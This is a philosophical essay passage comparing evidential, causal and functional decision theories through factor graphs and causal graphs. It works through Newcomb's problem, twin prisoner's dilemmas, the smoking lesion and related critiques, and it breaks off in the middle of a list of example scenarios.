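Heckerman and Shachter use a conditional version of unresponsiveness to allow other variables to be causes. A variable x is unresponsive in states limited by y if, in each possible state, any two acts that give y the same value also give x the same value. The causes of x are a smallest set of variables that limits x in this way. For example, if a doctor's recommendation affects a patient's recovery only by changing whether the patient takes a drug, taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

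An outcome can be responsive to a decision yet statistically independent of it. If someone bets on a fair coin, she wins with probability 0.5 whether she chooses heads or tails, so winning is independent of her bet. But in each state of the world (here, each result of the toss), a different bet would have changed whether she won, so her bet is a cause of her winning.

On this definition, the direction of causation can depend on which decisions are available. Heckerman and Shachter describe a gas in a cylinder with a movable top. If the experimenter places weights on the top and lets it move freely, she sets the pressure, which is then a cause of volume. If she instead fixes the top at a chosen height, she sets the volume, which is then a cause of pressure. She cannot do both at once. A factor graph could represent the physical law as an undirected constraint between pressure and volume, and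 the experimenter's decision would then determine the direction of causation.

This suggests using a factor graph that contains only constraints and letting the agent's options determine the arrows. But that does not resolve the twin dilemma. Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. An agent who accepts that the lesion would be there whatever she did must therefore treat her choice as no evidence about it, so she smokes. If she accepts the same about her twin's choice, she must treat that as independent too, so she defects. If she insists that her twin's choice depends on hers, the theorem implies that it responds to hers, and by the definition she causes it.

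The framework cannot represent a variable that is correlated with the agent's decision but does not respond to it. Newcomb's problem, as most people describe it, contains such a variable. The proof assumes that the agent's choice gives no information about the state of the world, and an EDT agent who takes one box rejects that assumption.

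## Two agents that run the same computation

Under CDT+E, twins cooperate because each supposes that every provably equivalent agent makes the same choice. FDT uses a similar supposition but represents it with an extra node in the graph for the output of the agent's decision function. The agent chooses a value for that node instead of for her physical act. The idea comes from FDT's forerunner, timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that some graphs need such a node even when nobody is making a decision.

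### Why a computation needs its own variable

Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, and a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. Before you do the multiplication yourself, you might give each answer a probability of 0.5, but you would be almost certain that the two displays will agree.

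An ordinary causal graph cannot represent both of these beliefs. You already know the calculators' complete physical state, which screens off the factory even if they both came from the same one. The displays are therefore independent on such a graph, and the probability that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 is 0.25. A ticket that pays $100 in that case would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody sensible would pay even 10 cents for it.

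Yudkowsky therefore adds an unobserved node for the output of the computation and connects it to both displays. This also distinguishes a shared computation from a common cause. Two choices linked only by a common cause become independent once you know all their physical causes, but choices that share a computation remain dependent until you work out its output. The node represents uncertainty that an agent who knew all of mathematics would not have. Yudkowsky does not claim that computations exist somewhere and act on the displays.

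He finds Bayesian networks poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty, and calls it somewhat ad hoc to draw an arrow from a computation to an imperfect prediction of it. A factor graph can represent the relationship without an arrow. The statement "A implies B" becomes a factor that equals 0 when A is true and B is false, and 1 otherwise. Under any distribution with this factor, B is at least as probable as A, as the implication requires. An equality constraint combines "A implies B" and "B implies A".

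### Three operations on one graph

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let a be the agent's act, b her twin's act and d the output of the function they both run. Then

p(a, b, d) = h(d) × [a = d] × [b = d] / Z

Each square bracket is an equality constraint, and h(d) is the probability the agent assigns to each output before she computes it. Drawing the dilemma this way is a modelling choice, but each of the three theories' own definitions determines how that theory applies to the graph.

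*EDT conditions on a.* Clamping a at "cooperate" forces d, and therefore b, to be "cooperate". Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

CDT cuts the constraint on a by removing the factor [a = d], so the agent sets a directly. Her twin's act still equals d, so the twin cooperates with the probability the agent assigns to d being "cooperate". Her own act no longer changes that probability, so she defects, as before.

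*FDT sets d.* This removes the factor h(d) but keeps both constraints, so both twins take the action d. The agent gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so she cooperates.

In symbols, FDT is the rule

choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

where F is the agent's decision function, x is the information it takes in, and d stands for F(x). The agent's model contains a variable for the output of the very calculation she is performing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value.

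EDT and FDT must agree on this graph. If a always equals d, then "a is cooperate" and "d is cooperate" are true in the same cases, so conditioning on one is the same as conditioning on the other. Setting d instead of conditioning on it makes no difference either, because it removes only the factor h(d), a bias on d alone, which cancels when we condition on d.

CDT, by contrast, can depend heavily on h(d). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs her $1,000. Let q be her probability that she will stay in Damascus. CDT removes the constraint on her act, so staying is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000 × q − 1,000. CDT recommends fleeing if q is above 0.5005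 and staying if q is below it, so as soon as she expects to do one thing, it recommends the other. EDT and FDT agents both stay, since they die either way and staying saves $1,000.

If the CDT agent settles at 0.5005, she values each option at $499,500, as though she had an even chance of surviving. Somebody then offers her a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, for $1. The coin would give her a real even chance, but she calculates that it adds nothing to what she already has, so she turns it down. I think this is stronger evidence against cutting the constraint than the twin dilemma, because it does not depend on intuitions about cooperation.

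### The smoking lesion with a node for the computation

Yudkowsky and Soares put the smoking lesion on such a graph by assuming that the lesion changes what a person wants. There are then two computations, a decision function for people with the lesion, which outputs s, and another for people without it, which outputs n. The agent's act equals s if she has the lesion and n if she does not, so the lesion works like the switch on one of Winn's gates. She cannot tell which function is hers.

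Suppose she has the lesion without knowing it. With the earlier figures, she gives the lesion a probability of 0.2, thinks that s is "smoke" with probability 0.8, and thinks that n is "smoke" with probability 0.2. The three operations give:

| Operation | Smoking is worth | Refraining is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition on the act (EDT)** | −40 | −14.7 |
| **Set the act (CDT)** | −16 | −26 |
| **Set s (FDT)** | −22.4 | −24.4 |

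Setting s changes only what she does if she has the lesion. It does not change the probability of the lesion, so the expected loss from cancer is 26 either way. Smoking is therefore better by 0.2 × 10 = 2, a smaller margin than under CDT, but she still smokes.

Yudkowsky uses a variant in which a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and makes them chew gum, which protects against abscesses. Of the people with the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% if they do not. Of the people without it, 8% die if they chew gum and 11% if they do not. He supposes that carriers run one decision function, which outputs "chew", and everyone else runs another, which outputs "avoid". The probability of death is then 89% given chewing and 11% given avoiding gum, so an EDT agent avoids it. But if the carriers' function output "avoid" instead, all carriers would avoid gum. Avoiding it would no longer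 indicate that someone lacks the gene, and 99% of carriers would die instead of 89%.

Both models assume that the lesion or gene determines which function a person's brain runs but not what that function outputs, which is a mathematical fact. So no factor connects the lesion to s, the function's output. On such a graph, conditioning on s gives the same probabilities as setting it, so FDT amounts to EDT applied to the computation instead of the act.

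Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion problem. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. The statistics that deter an EDT agent from smoking must come from people who decide differently from her, and she must be unaware of this.

### Unreliable copies

Real twins do not match perfectly. Suppose the twin runs the agent's function with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The constraint [b = d] then becomes a factor worth (1 + r)/2 when b and d match and (1 − r)/2 when they differ. This is a coupling with w = (1 + r)/(1 − r), so the imperfect twin of the earlier sections, who matches with probability 0.8, has r = 0.6. Setting d gives:

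E[U | do(d = cooperate)] = 1.5 + 1.5r

E[U | do(d = defect)] = 3 − 2r

An FDT agent cooperates when r exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43). EDT gives the same threshold if the agent's own act always equals d.

EDT and FDT recommend different acts if the agent, too, can fail to carry out the function's output. Suppose each twin carries out the output d with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin, and both outputs are equally likely beforehand. Each act then matches d with probability 0.8, and the acts match each other with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An EDT agent who conditions on her act values cooperating at 2.04 and defecting at 2.28, so she defects. If an FDT agent sets d to "cooperate", both twins cooperate with probability 0.64, only her twin cooperates with probability 0.16, and both defect with probability 0.04. Setting d to "cooperate" is therefore worth 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.04 ×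 1 = 2.76, compared with 1.56 for "defect", so the FDT agent chooses "cooperate".

In a more striking example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the chance of a ray is 1 in 10,000, and the agent is so sure she will decide on the $1 that she gives deciding on the $100 a probability of 1 in 100,000. If she finds herself taking the $100, a ray is the more likely explanation, with probability 0.91. The expected value of taking the $100 is then about $100 − $909 = −$809, so an EDT agent takes the $1. An FDT agent evaluates each option by setting her decision, which doesn't affect the chance of a ray, so she takes the $100.

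A bias towards an act cancels when the agent conditions on that act. Here the bias is on d, but the agent conditions on a, which is one step away, so the bias stays in the calculation. A defender of EDT can reply that a slip is not a choice, and that the agent should condition on d. This gives the right answer, but the defender then has to accept the extra node.

### A box that the agent can see into

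EDT and FDT can also disagree when nobody slips, if the agent has seen something that depends on a prediction of her act. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put a million in the second box if he predicted that she would take only that box if she saw it was full. She sees that it is full.

An EDT agent clamps the contents at "full", which screens off the prediction from her act. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both, as does a CDT agent. A predictor who knows this will almost always leave the second box empty for them.

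The FDT agent's graph has two nodes for her function, one for its output when she sees a full box and one for its output when she sees an empty box. The contents determine which of the two controls her act. She does not condition on what she sees. It only tells her which node to set. If q is the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the first node is worth:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

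both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, with the million in plain view. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning an act for each thing she might see:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **One box** | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| **One box** | One box | $990,000 |
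| **Both boxes** | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| **Both boxes** | One box | $10,010 |

An EDT agent who conditioned on her policy before seeing the observation would pick the same row. FDT's advantage here comes from setting aside the observation, not from intervening instead of conditioning.

Blackmail has the same structure. A blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless she pays him $1,000. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay. Let e be the probability that he mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.001, even after she has received the threat.

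The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later called this advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises, so he also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with more money. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box.

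He then describes a case in which FDT does badly even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 10, a life with children 4 and never existing 0. Suppose also that the father followed FDT with probability 0.8, and that he would have had children if he didn't follow it. If FDT outputs "have children", the man gets 4. If it outputs "don't", he exists with probability only 0.2, so his expected value is 2. An FDT agent therefore has children and gets 4, while a CDT agent with the same father stays childless and gets 10.

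Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Excluding the father's case because its outcome depends on what he did would also exclude the twin dilemma, where the outcome depends on what the twin does. Until a definition separates the two cases, the claim that FDT wins all fair problems is hard to test.

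Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what agents want. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, she values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and an outcome where only one twin cooperates at 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other twin does, so CDT agents cooperate. But such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Supposing something impossible

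The most serious difficulty is that the operation itself requires an agent to suppose something mathematically false. If F is a deterministic function, F(x) has only one value as a matter of logic, just as 678 × 987 does, so when an agent compares two values of d, at least one of them is impossible.

On a factor graph, this can make the calculation fail. Suppose the agent's model includes a theorem e that she knows is true, and the constraint that e implies d = cooperate. If she sets d to "defect" and changes nothing else, the constraints contradict each other and the graph defines no distribution. To continue, she has to remove either the theorem or the implication, and FDT has no rule for choosing between them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that she already has a graph showing what depends on d. They describe finding such a graph as perhaps the largest open problem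 for their theory.

Schwarz has three specific worries. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

Second, the agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. Her numbers then break the rule that a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so they are not probabilities in the usual sense.

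The third worry is that the supposition concerns a function in general, with no date or place, so it is unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same under it. Suppose one act is better by 1 in the agent's present problem, but the opposite answer would be better by 3 in a different problem faced by another FDT agent. If a constraint ties the two outputs together, she should choose the worse act here for the sake of the gain there; otherwise, she should choose the better one.

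Yudkowsky replies that every agent who deliberates imagines impossible worlds, because she will perform only one of the acts she considers. In his view, this is a problem only when she can see that a world is impossible. An FDT agent does not yet know her output, so neither value of d contradicts anything she knows. A CDT agent who imagines defecting while her exact copy cooperates is imagining one computation with two different results, which she can see is impossible. But she could answer that she is imagining her hand moving differently, as it might after a cosmic ray strike, which would not contradict any theorem. Yudkowsky's reply also explains only why an agent can give both outputs a positive probability, not which other facts would change along with d.

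Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who cooperates in this problem, which is an ordinary contingent claim. If a predictor studied her, her character is one of the causes of his prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which an agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that she must then also imagine the predictor responding as if her actual function had behaved like the new one. Schwarz's proposal faces a similar problem in the twin dilemma, where supposing that the agent has a different character changes her twin's only if a further constraint makes the two characters equal.

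A related objection concerns agents who are similar but not identical. It is hard to say whether a brother's decision, or the result of a predictor's simplified model, would change if the agent's function had a different output. For some of these cases, Yudkowsky answers that two different procedures can share a node if they provably give the same result. For example, the shortcut Gauss used as a schoolboy to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 provably gives the same total, 5050, as adding them one by one. A predictor's model that leaves out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls, may be able to share a node with the agent's function in the same way. When there is no proof, the modeller has to assign a number to how well the two match, as with r above.

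### Cutting and forgetting

Some defenders of FDT have tried to define what it means to set the output of a computation. The operation involves separate choices about whether to cut the links between d and whatever determines it, and whether to forget observations that depend on d, such as the sight of a full box.

A made-up example shows why cutting matters. A trustworthy mathematician tells the agent that he has proved she will hand over $10 exactly if the trillionth digit of π is even. She will receive $100 if the digit is even, whether or not she pays. If she conditions on her output, paying is worth $90 and refusing nothing. If she cuts the link, the digit is even with probability 0.5 whatever she does, so paying is worth $40 and refusing $50. The case is a smoking lesion made of mathematics, and most people would refuse. Combining it with transparent Newcomb gives a different pair of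 answers for each way of making the two choices:

| | Keep observations that depend on d | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut the links into d** | Both boxes, refuse to pay | One box, refuse to pay |
| **Leave the links in place** | Both boxes, pay | One box, pay |

The top right cell is FDT. To reach it, an agent would follow these steps:

1. Go back to a state of knowledge in which she has not yet worked out d or anything that follows from it.
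2. Find out which facts depend on which, using the patterns of independence among them, as one would for ordinary causes.
3. Erase the observations that depend on d and keep the rest.
4. Cut the links into d, set it to each value in turn and compare the results.

The first two steps still rely mostly on judgment. Once a mathematical fact has probability 1, it is independent of everything else, so the agent has to forget it before she can find its place in the graph. She also has to forget whatever would let her derive it again, and nobody has a general method for that. The second step is difficult because one equality constraint ties d to the digit of π and another ties the twin's act to d. FDT requires the agent to cut the first constraint and keep the second, but the factors themselves don't show which one to cut.

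### Looking for matching processes

A more practical approach avoids defining when two computations are the same. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth. She then looks for processes in the world that probably respond like her own decision process, and estimates how likely each match is to be real. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if the match were real, allowing for the chance that it is not. She adopts that policy if it is worth more than CDT's recommendation.

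For a twin who is a copy with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin, this gives the same threshold as before, 3/7. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better once the probability that the prediction tracks her decision exceeds 0.001. This also answers the objection that FDT must switch abruptly when a crude predictor becomes sophisticated enough to count as running the agent's function. The advice still changes at some point, but the difference in value between the two options passes smoothly through zero, as it does in any decision under uncertainty.

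The agent still needs a way to test whether two processes run the same computation, and she can't rely on whether their outputs look alike. Suppose a calculator works normally except that it reverses the sign of every answer. Its display differs from an ordinary calculator's whenever the answer isn't zero, but anyone who knows one display can work out the other. A factor graph can represent this relation with a constraint that equals 1 when one value is minus the other. But if any relabelling is allowed, two yes-or-no variables with known values can always be made to match, so the agent has to compare the two processes over many different inputs.

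Varying the inputs also distinguishes the twin from the lesion and the digit of π. The graph can include a node x for the payoffs that the agent and her twin both face. If somebody changes the payoffs, the agent's decision may change, and her twin's changes with it, but the lesion and the digit stay the same. An ordinary intervention on x therefore provides evidence about which constraints to keep, without requiring us to suppose anything impossible.

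The factor graph represents shared computations, unequal copies and implications between theorems without arrows, and it shows which factor each decision theory removes. The modeller still has to choose which constraints to keep when d changes. Varying the payoffs shows that F(x) and the twin's act agree for every x anyone has tried. But the agent faces one particular x, for which F has only one value. To conclude that her twin would have defected if that value had been different, she has to assume that the agreement extends to a case that cannot occur.

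## Can a causal graph do the same work?

An agent can avoid supposing anything impossible if an ordinary physical state links her act to the prediction. Many stories about predictors suggest such a state, since the predictor has scanned her brain or studied her character, and the same brain or character produces her act. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the general principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. If the principle always holds, every coupling between an act and a prediction comes from a causal graph with a node missing. The modeller should then restore the node and draw arrows from it to the act and the prediction, which would make a factor without a direction unnecessary.

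### Spohn's decision state

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses such a node to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. Causal decision theorists usually explain why two-boxers end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, an answer Spohn came to find self-pitying.

His decision graphs are causal graphs in which no arrow enters the agent's act. The usual one for Newcomb's problem is

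act → money ← prediction

With this graph, CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual, and the predictor's record doesn't affect the calculation. If the graph also had an arrow from the act to the prediction, everybody would agree that one-boxing is better. But that arrow looks like backward causation, which Spohn rules out.

He explains his alternative with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. If a brain scanner detects the intention, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. She can foresee that at noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot sincerely form the intention.

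Spohn adds a node for her decision state, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention, together with the intention itself. If she decides only at noon, this state affects her drinking and nothing else. If she decides before midnight, the graph is

scanner reading ← decision state → drinking

She can now compare whole decision states. Being resolved to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, while being resolved not to drink brings neither. She therefore resolves to drink, and at noon she drinks, because Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of being resolved.

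He draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem:

prediction ← decision state → act

Suppose the act always follows the decision state, and the predictor reads that state with accuracy 0.99. Setting the state to one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and setting it to two-boxing $11,000, the same figures as under EDT, although every arrow is causal. If the modeller leaves the decision state out, the act and the prediction still depend on each other. The modeller can represent this dependence with what Spohn calls a shadow arrow from the act to the prediction.

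Ellery Eells, whose metatickle defence also relied on self-knowledge, had already added a decision state to the graph. In his version, an unknown cause influences both the decision state and the prediction:

prediction ← unknown cause → decision state → act

Here the predictor does not respond to the decision state. Setting that state to one-boxing leaves the contents of the box unchanged, so two-boxing is better. The recommendation depends on whether the arrow into the prediction starts at the decision state or at something earlier.

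Spohn compares the two graphs with two stories about smoking. In the usual story, which is the smoking lesion with a gene in place of the lesion, he recommends smoking. In his variant, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Suppose cancer has probability 0.9 with the desire and 0.1 without it. With the payoffs used earlier for the smoking lesion, wanting to smoke and smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80, while not wanting to smoke and not smoking is worth −10. Spohn concludes that a rational person would not even want to smoke. This advice is useful only if she can decide to stop wanting to smoke, which is harder than deciding not to smoke.

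Spohn denies that he has adopted EDT, since he still tells the person with the gene to smoke. He counts a correlation as a reason to act only when the agent's own intention is the common cause.

Spohn admits that timing may be a weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, because the agent may first hear of the problem when she is standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as people already believe there are no polar bears in Africa even if they have never thought about it. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion.

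Another difficulty arises if deliberation only reveals the agent's commitment, because she is then learning her decision state rather than setting it. Suppose she learns that she is committed to one box. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 whatever she does next, so taking both boxes would be worth $991,000 and taking one $990,000. Only her refusal to reconsider keeps her from taking both. In the toxin puzzle she has a reason to adopt a policy of not reconsidering, because the scientist pays her to be resolved by midnight. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who learns the rules after the predictor has filled the boxes never had an occasion to adopt that policy.

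### Nodes for decision rules

MacDermott and colleagues put upstream nodes into every graph in a systematic way. In a *mechanised causal graph*, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. The mechanism of a prediction is the method that produces it. In Newcomb's problem the decision rule influences the agent's payoff by two routes:

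decision rule → act → payoff

decision rule → prediction method → prediction → payoff

EDT and CDT keep their usual formulas, in which the agent conditions on her act or sets it, given what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as setting the decision rule R:

E[U | do(R = r)]

If the agent conditions on her act, she learns about her rule, and through it about the prediction. If she sets her act, she cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act gives no information about the prediction. If she sets her rule, the rule still affects both the act and the prediction, so she takes one box.

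FDT's formula also leaves out observations, which is why an FDT agent takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem while an EDT agent takes both. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT that ignored observations would also take one box, so FDT's unusual notion of causation is not needed to explain the result.

It is needed for the twins. A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, and there are two ways to understand an intervention on a program's policy. One is to change the compiled policy on the agent's own machine. The shared source code is then a common cause of both policies, and the twin's stays as it was. The other is to change how the source code compiles everywhere, which also changes the twin's policy. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of the second kind logical-causal, and draw an arrow from the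 agent's policy to her twin's. The advice is as follows:

| What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her act, by conditioning (EDT)** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Her act, by setting it (CDT)** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Her rule, set on her own machine** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Her rule, set wherever the code compiles (FDT)** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

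A physical node upstream of the act is therefore enough for one-boxing if the prediction depends on it, but it is not enough for cooperation with a twin. The direction of the arrow between the twins' policies also depends on whose choice the graph represents, since the other twin would reverse it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two policies could instead cause each other, but they model the problem from one agent's point of view. An equality constraint between the policies treats both agents alike, so it doesn't require choosing a point of view.

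### How far the prediction follows the decision theory

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* gives the upstream link a size. It describes Newcomb's problem with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term ε for everything else:

D := f₁(G, ε₁)

M := f₂(G, D, ε₂)

Y := f₃(G, D, ε₃)

A := f₄(G, D, M, ε₄)

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

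The symbol := means that the variables on the right cause the one on the left. G stands for background facts that the predictor uses, such as age and education. D is the agent's decision theory and M her beliefs about the situation. A is 1 if she takes both boxes, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to. x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000.

The equation for the prediction includes the agent's decision theory but not her act. The prediction depends on her decision theory if the predictor uses anything that her way of deciding affects, such as her eye movements or neural activity. If he uses only her age and education, changing her decision theory doesn't change his prediction.

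To compare decision theories, the paper takes the position of a policy-maker who could make everybody follow the same one, through education for example. If everybody followed theory d, the average payoff would be

E[U(d)] = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(prediction of two-boxing under d))

If their beliefs are accurate, CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one as long as the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing prediction under CDT minus the same probability under EDT. Then

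E[U(CDT)] − E[U(EDT)] = x − zΔ

CDT agents do better on average when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 here. If the decision theory has no effect on the prediction, Δ is 0 and CDT agents average $1,000 more. If the predictor is 99% accurate under either policy, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and EDT agents average $979,000 more.

Suppose the predictor reads the agent's decision state with probability k, at an accuracy of 0.99, and otherwise relies on background facts that a change of theory would not alter. Then Δ = 0.98k, with Eells's graph at one end of the scale (k = 0) and Spohn's at the other (k = 1). One-boxing theories do better once k exceeds about 0.00102, or slightly more than one case in a thousand. k cannot be inferred from the predictor's past record, because background facts could in principle produce the same record.

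The paper also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which each agent maximises her own utility instead of a population average. If smoking suits 60% of people and harms the rest, everyone smokes under CDT as the paper defines it, while under personal decision theory each person does what suits her. The paper proves that no theory does better if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the theory also affects the prediction. Agents who follow personal decision theory take both boxes there and do no better than CDT agents.

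A two-boxer can accept this analysis. She can agree that a policy-maker should teach one-boxing when Δ is large, because the teaching would cause predictors to fill more boxes, and still hold that an agent facing a box that is already full or empty should take both boxes. The calculation ranks theories by the effects of adopting them, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether that ranking should govern a choice made after the prediction.

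### How the predictor works

Neal analyses two prediction mechanisms, the first of which is statistical. The predictor sorts people into categories and knows what share of each category takes one box. In one example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guessed the more common act in each category, he would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can equalize the two rates by predicting one-boxing for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

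He could learn the shares by telling volunteers, before it is true, that they face a reliable predictor, and watching what they do. Neal considers this expensive and unethical but feasible.

EDT and CDT disagree about this predictor only if the agent doesn't know her category or how its members behave. Suppose she knows that she is in the larger category and that the predictor expects one-boxing from 13.9% of its members. The box is then full with probability 0.139 whatever she does, so EDT also tells her to take both boxes. Her choice is evidence about her category if she doesn't know it, and about how its members behave if she knows only the category. For an agent who knows only her category, Neal calculates the probability she should assign to the prediction matching her act. He assumes that the predictor is 70% accurate overall, that there are two categories, and that she starts with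 the same uncertainty about how the members of each behave. The probability is 0.7 if the categories are equal in size. If they contain 60% and 40% of people, it is 0.727 for someone in the larger and 0.660 for someone in the smaller.

The upstream node is now a large collection of influences, such as genes, education and books, that the agent shares with the people in the predictor's data. Neal argues that the agent does not need to identify these influences, because CDT's case for taking both boxes holds whatever they are.

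He supports this with an *impersonal* version, in which the predictor fills every opaque box if most people are one-boxers and leaves every one empty otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 0.8 or 0.2. If a participant thinks these are equally likely and considers herself typical, her own one-boxing should raise her probability that the share is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box. But within any population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, which removes the most persuasive argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up rich while two-boxers around them end up poor. A defender of EDT can still reply that mostly one-boxing populations are richer than mostly two-boxing ones, though a single participant does not choose which population she belongs to.

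The second mechanism is simulation, which Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require. He takes the simulation to be conscious because he assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on its material. The agent gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

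0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

This calculation does not depend on how accurate the simulation is. It does require the agent to care about the real participant even if she herself is the simulation. If she did not, only the $1,000 would count, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

Neal treats the prisoner's dilemma as similar to the impersonal problem. In his example, two embezzlers can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for herself. One of them, Alice, is uncertain what share of people like her would cooperate, and her own choice is evidence about that share. If her knowledge is equivalent to having watched n people, half of whom cooperated, then cooperating raises her probability that the other cooperates from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1/(2n + 2), and defecting lowers it by the same amount. EDT favours cooperation when this shift exceeds 0.0005, that is, when n is below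 about 1,000. Neal still recommends defecting, because the shared influences have already had their effect on the other person. His comparison suits two people drawn from one population better than it suits an agent and her exact copy, since the agent's evidence about her copy does not come from a population average.

### Where the upstream node stops being a cause

Suppose somebody copies the agent, sends the copy to a planet ten light years away, and gives both of them the twin prisoner's dilemma on the same day. The copying is a physical common cause of their choices, but it is in the past and neither can change it. The agent's present decision state is also physical, but it cannot affect the copy for at least ten years. Spohn's graph fits this case only if the agent made up her mind before the copying, so that one decision state led to both acts. If each begins to deliberate after they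 separate, no physical node that the agent settles now is a cause of the copy's choice.

Two agents might also have no relevant history in common. Two civilisations, for example, could independently build machines that run the same decision procedure. Reichenbach's principle would require a physical event that made the machines alike, and there may be none. Even where there is one, it does not explain all of the correlation. Yudkowsky's two calculators remain correlated for someone who knows their complete physical states but has not done the multiplication.

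A modeller can add a node for the result of the computation and draw arrows from it to both machines, as FDT does. The diagram then looks like a causal graph, but it fails MacDermott and colleagues' requirement for causal models. We can measure a procedure's output by running it, but no experiment can make the same procedure give a different output for the same input. If an engineer changed how the code compiles on every machine, the machines would run a different procedure.

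The causal reconstruction therefore works when the predictor examines a physical state that the agent can still determine. For separated copies and independently built machines, using an arrow from a mathematical node gives no experimental predictions beyond those of an equality constraint.

### What the arrows add

Where the upstream node is physical, the arrows do contain information that a factor graph lacks. Two made-up versions of Newcomb's problem illustrate this:

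- *The scanner.* The agent is equally likely to be in either decision state. The predictor reads the state with accuracy 0.99 and fills the box if it is one-boxing.
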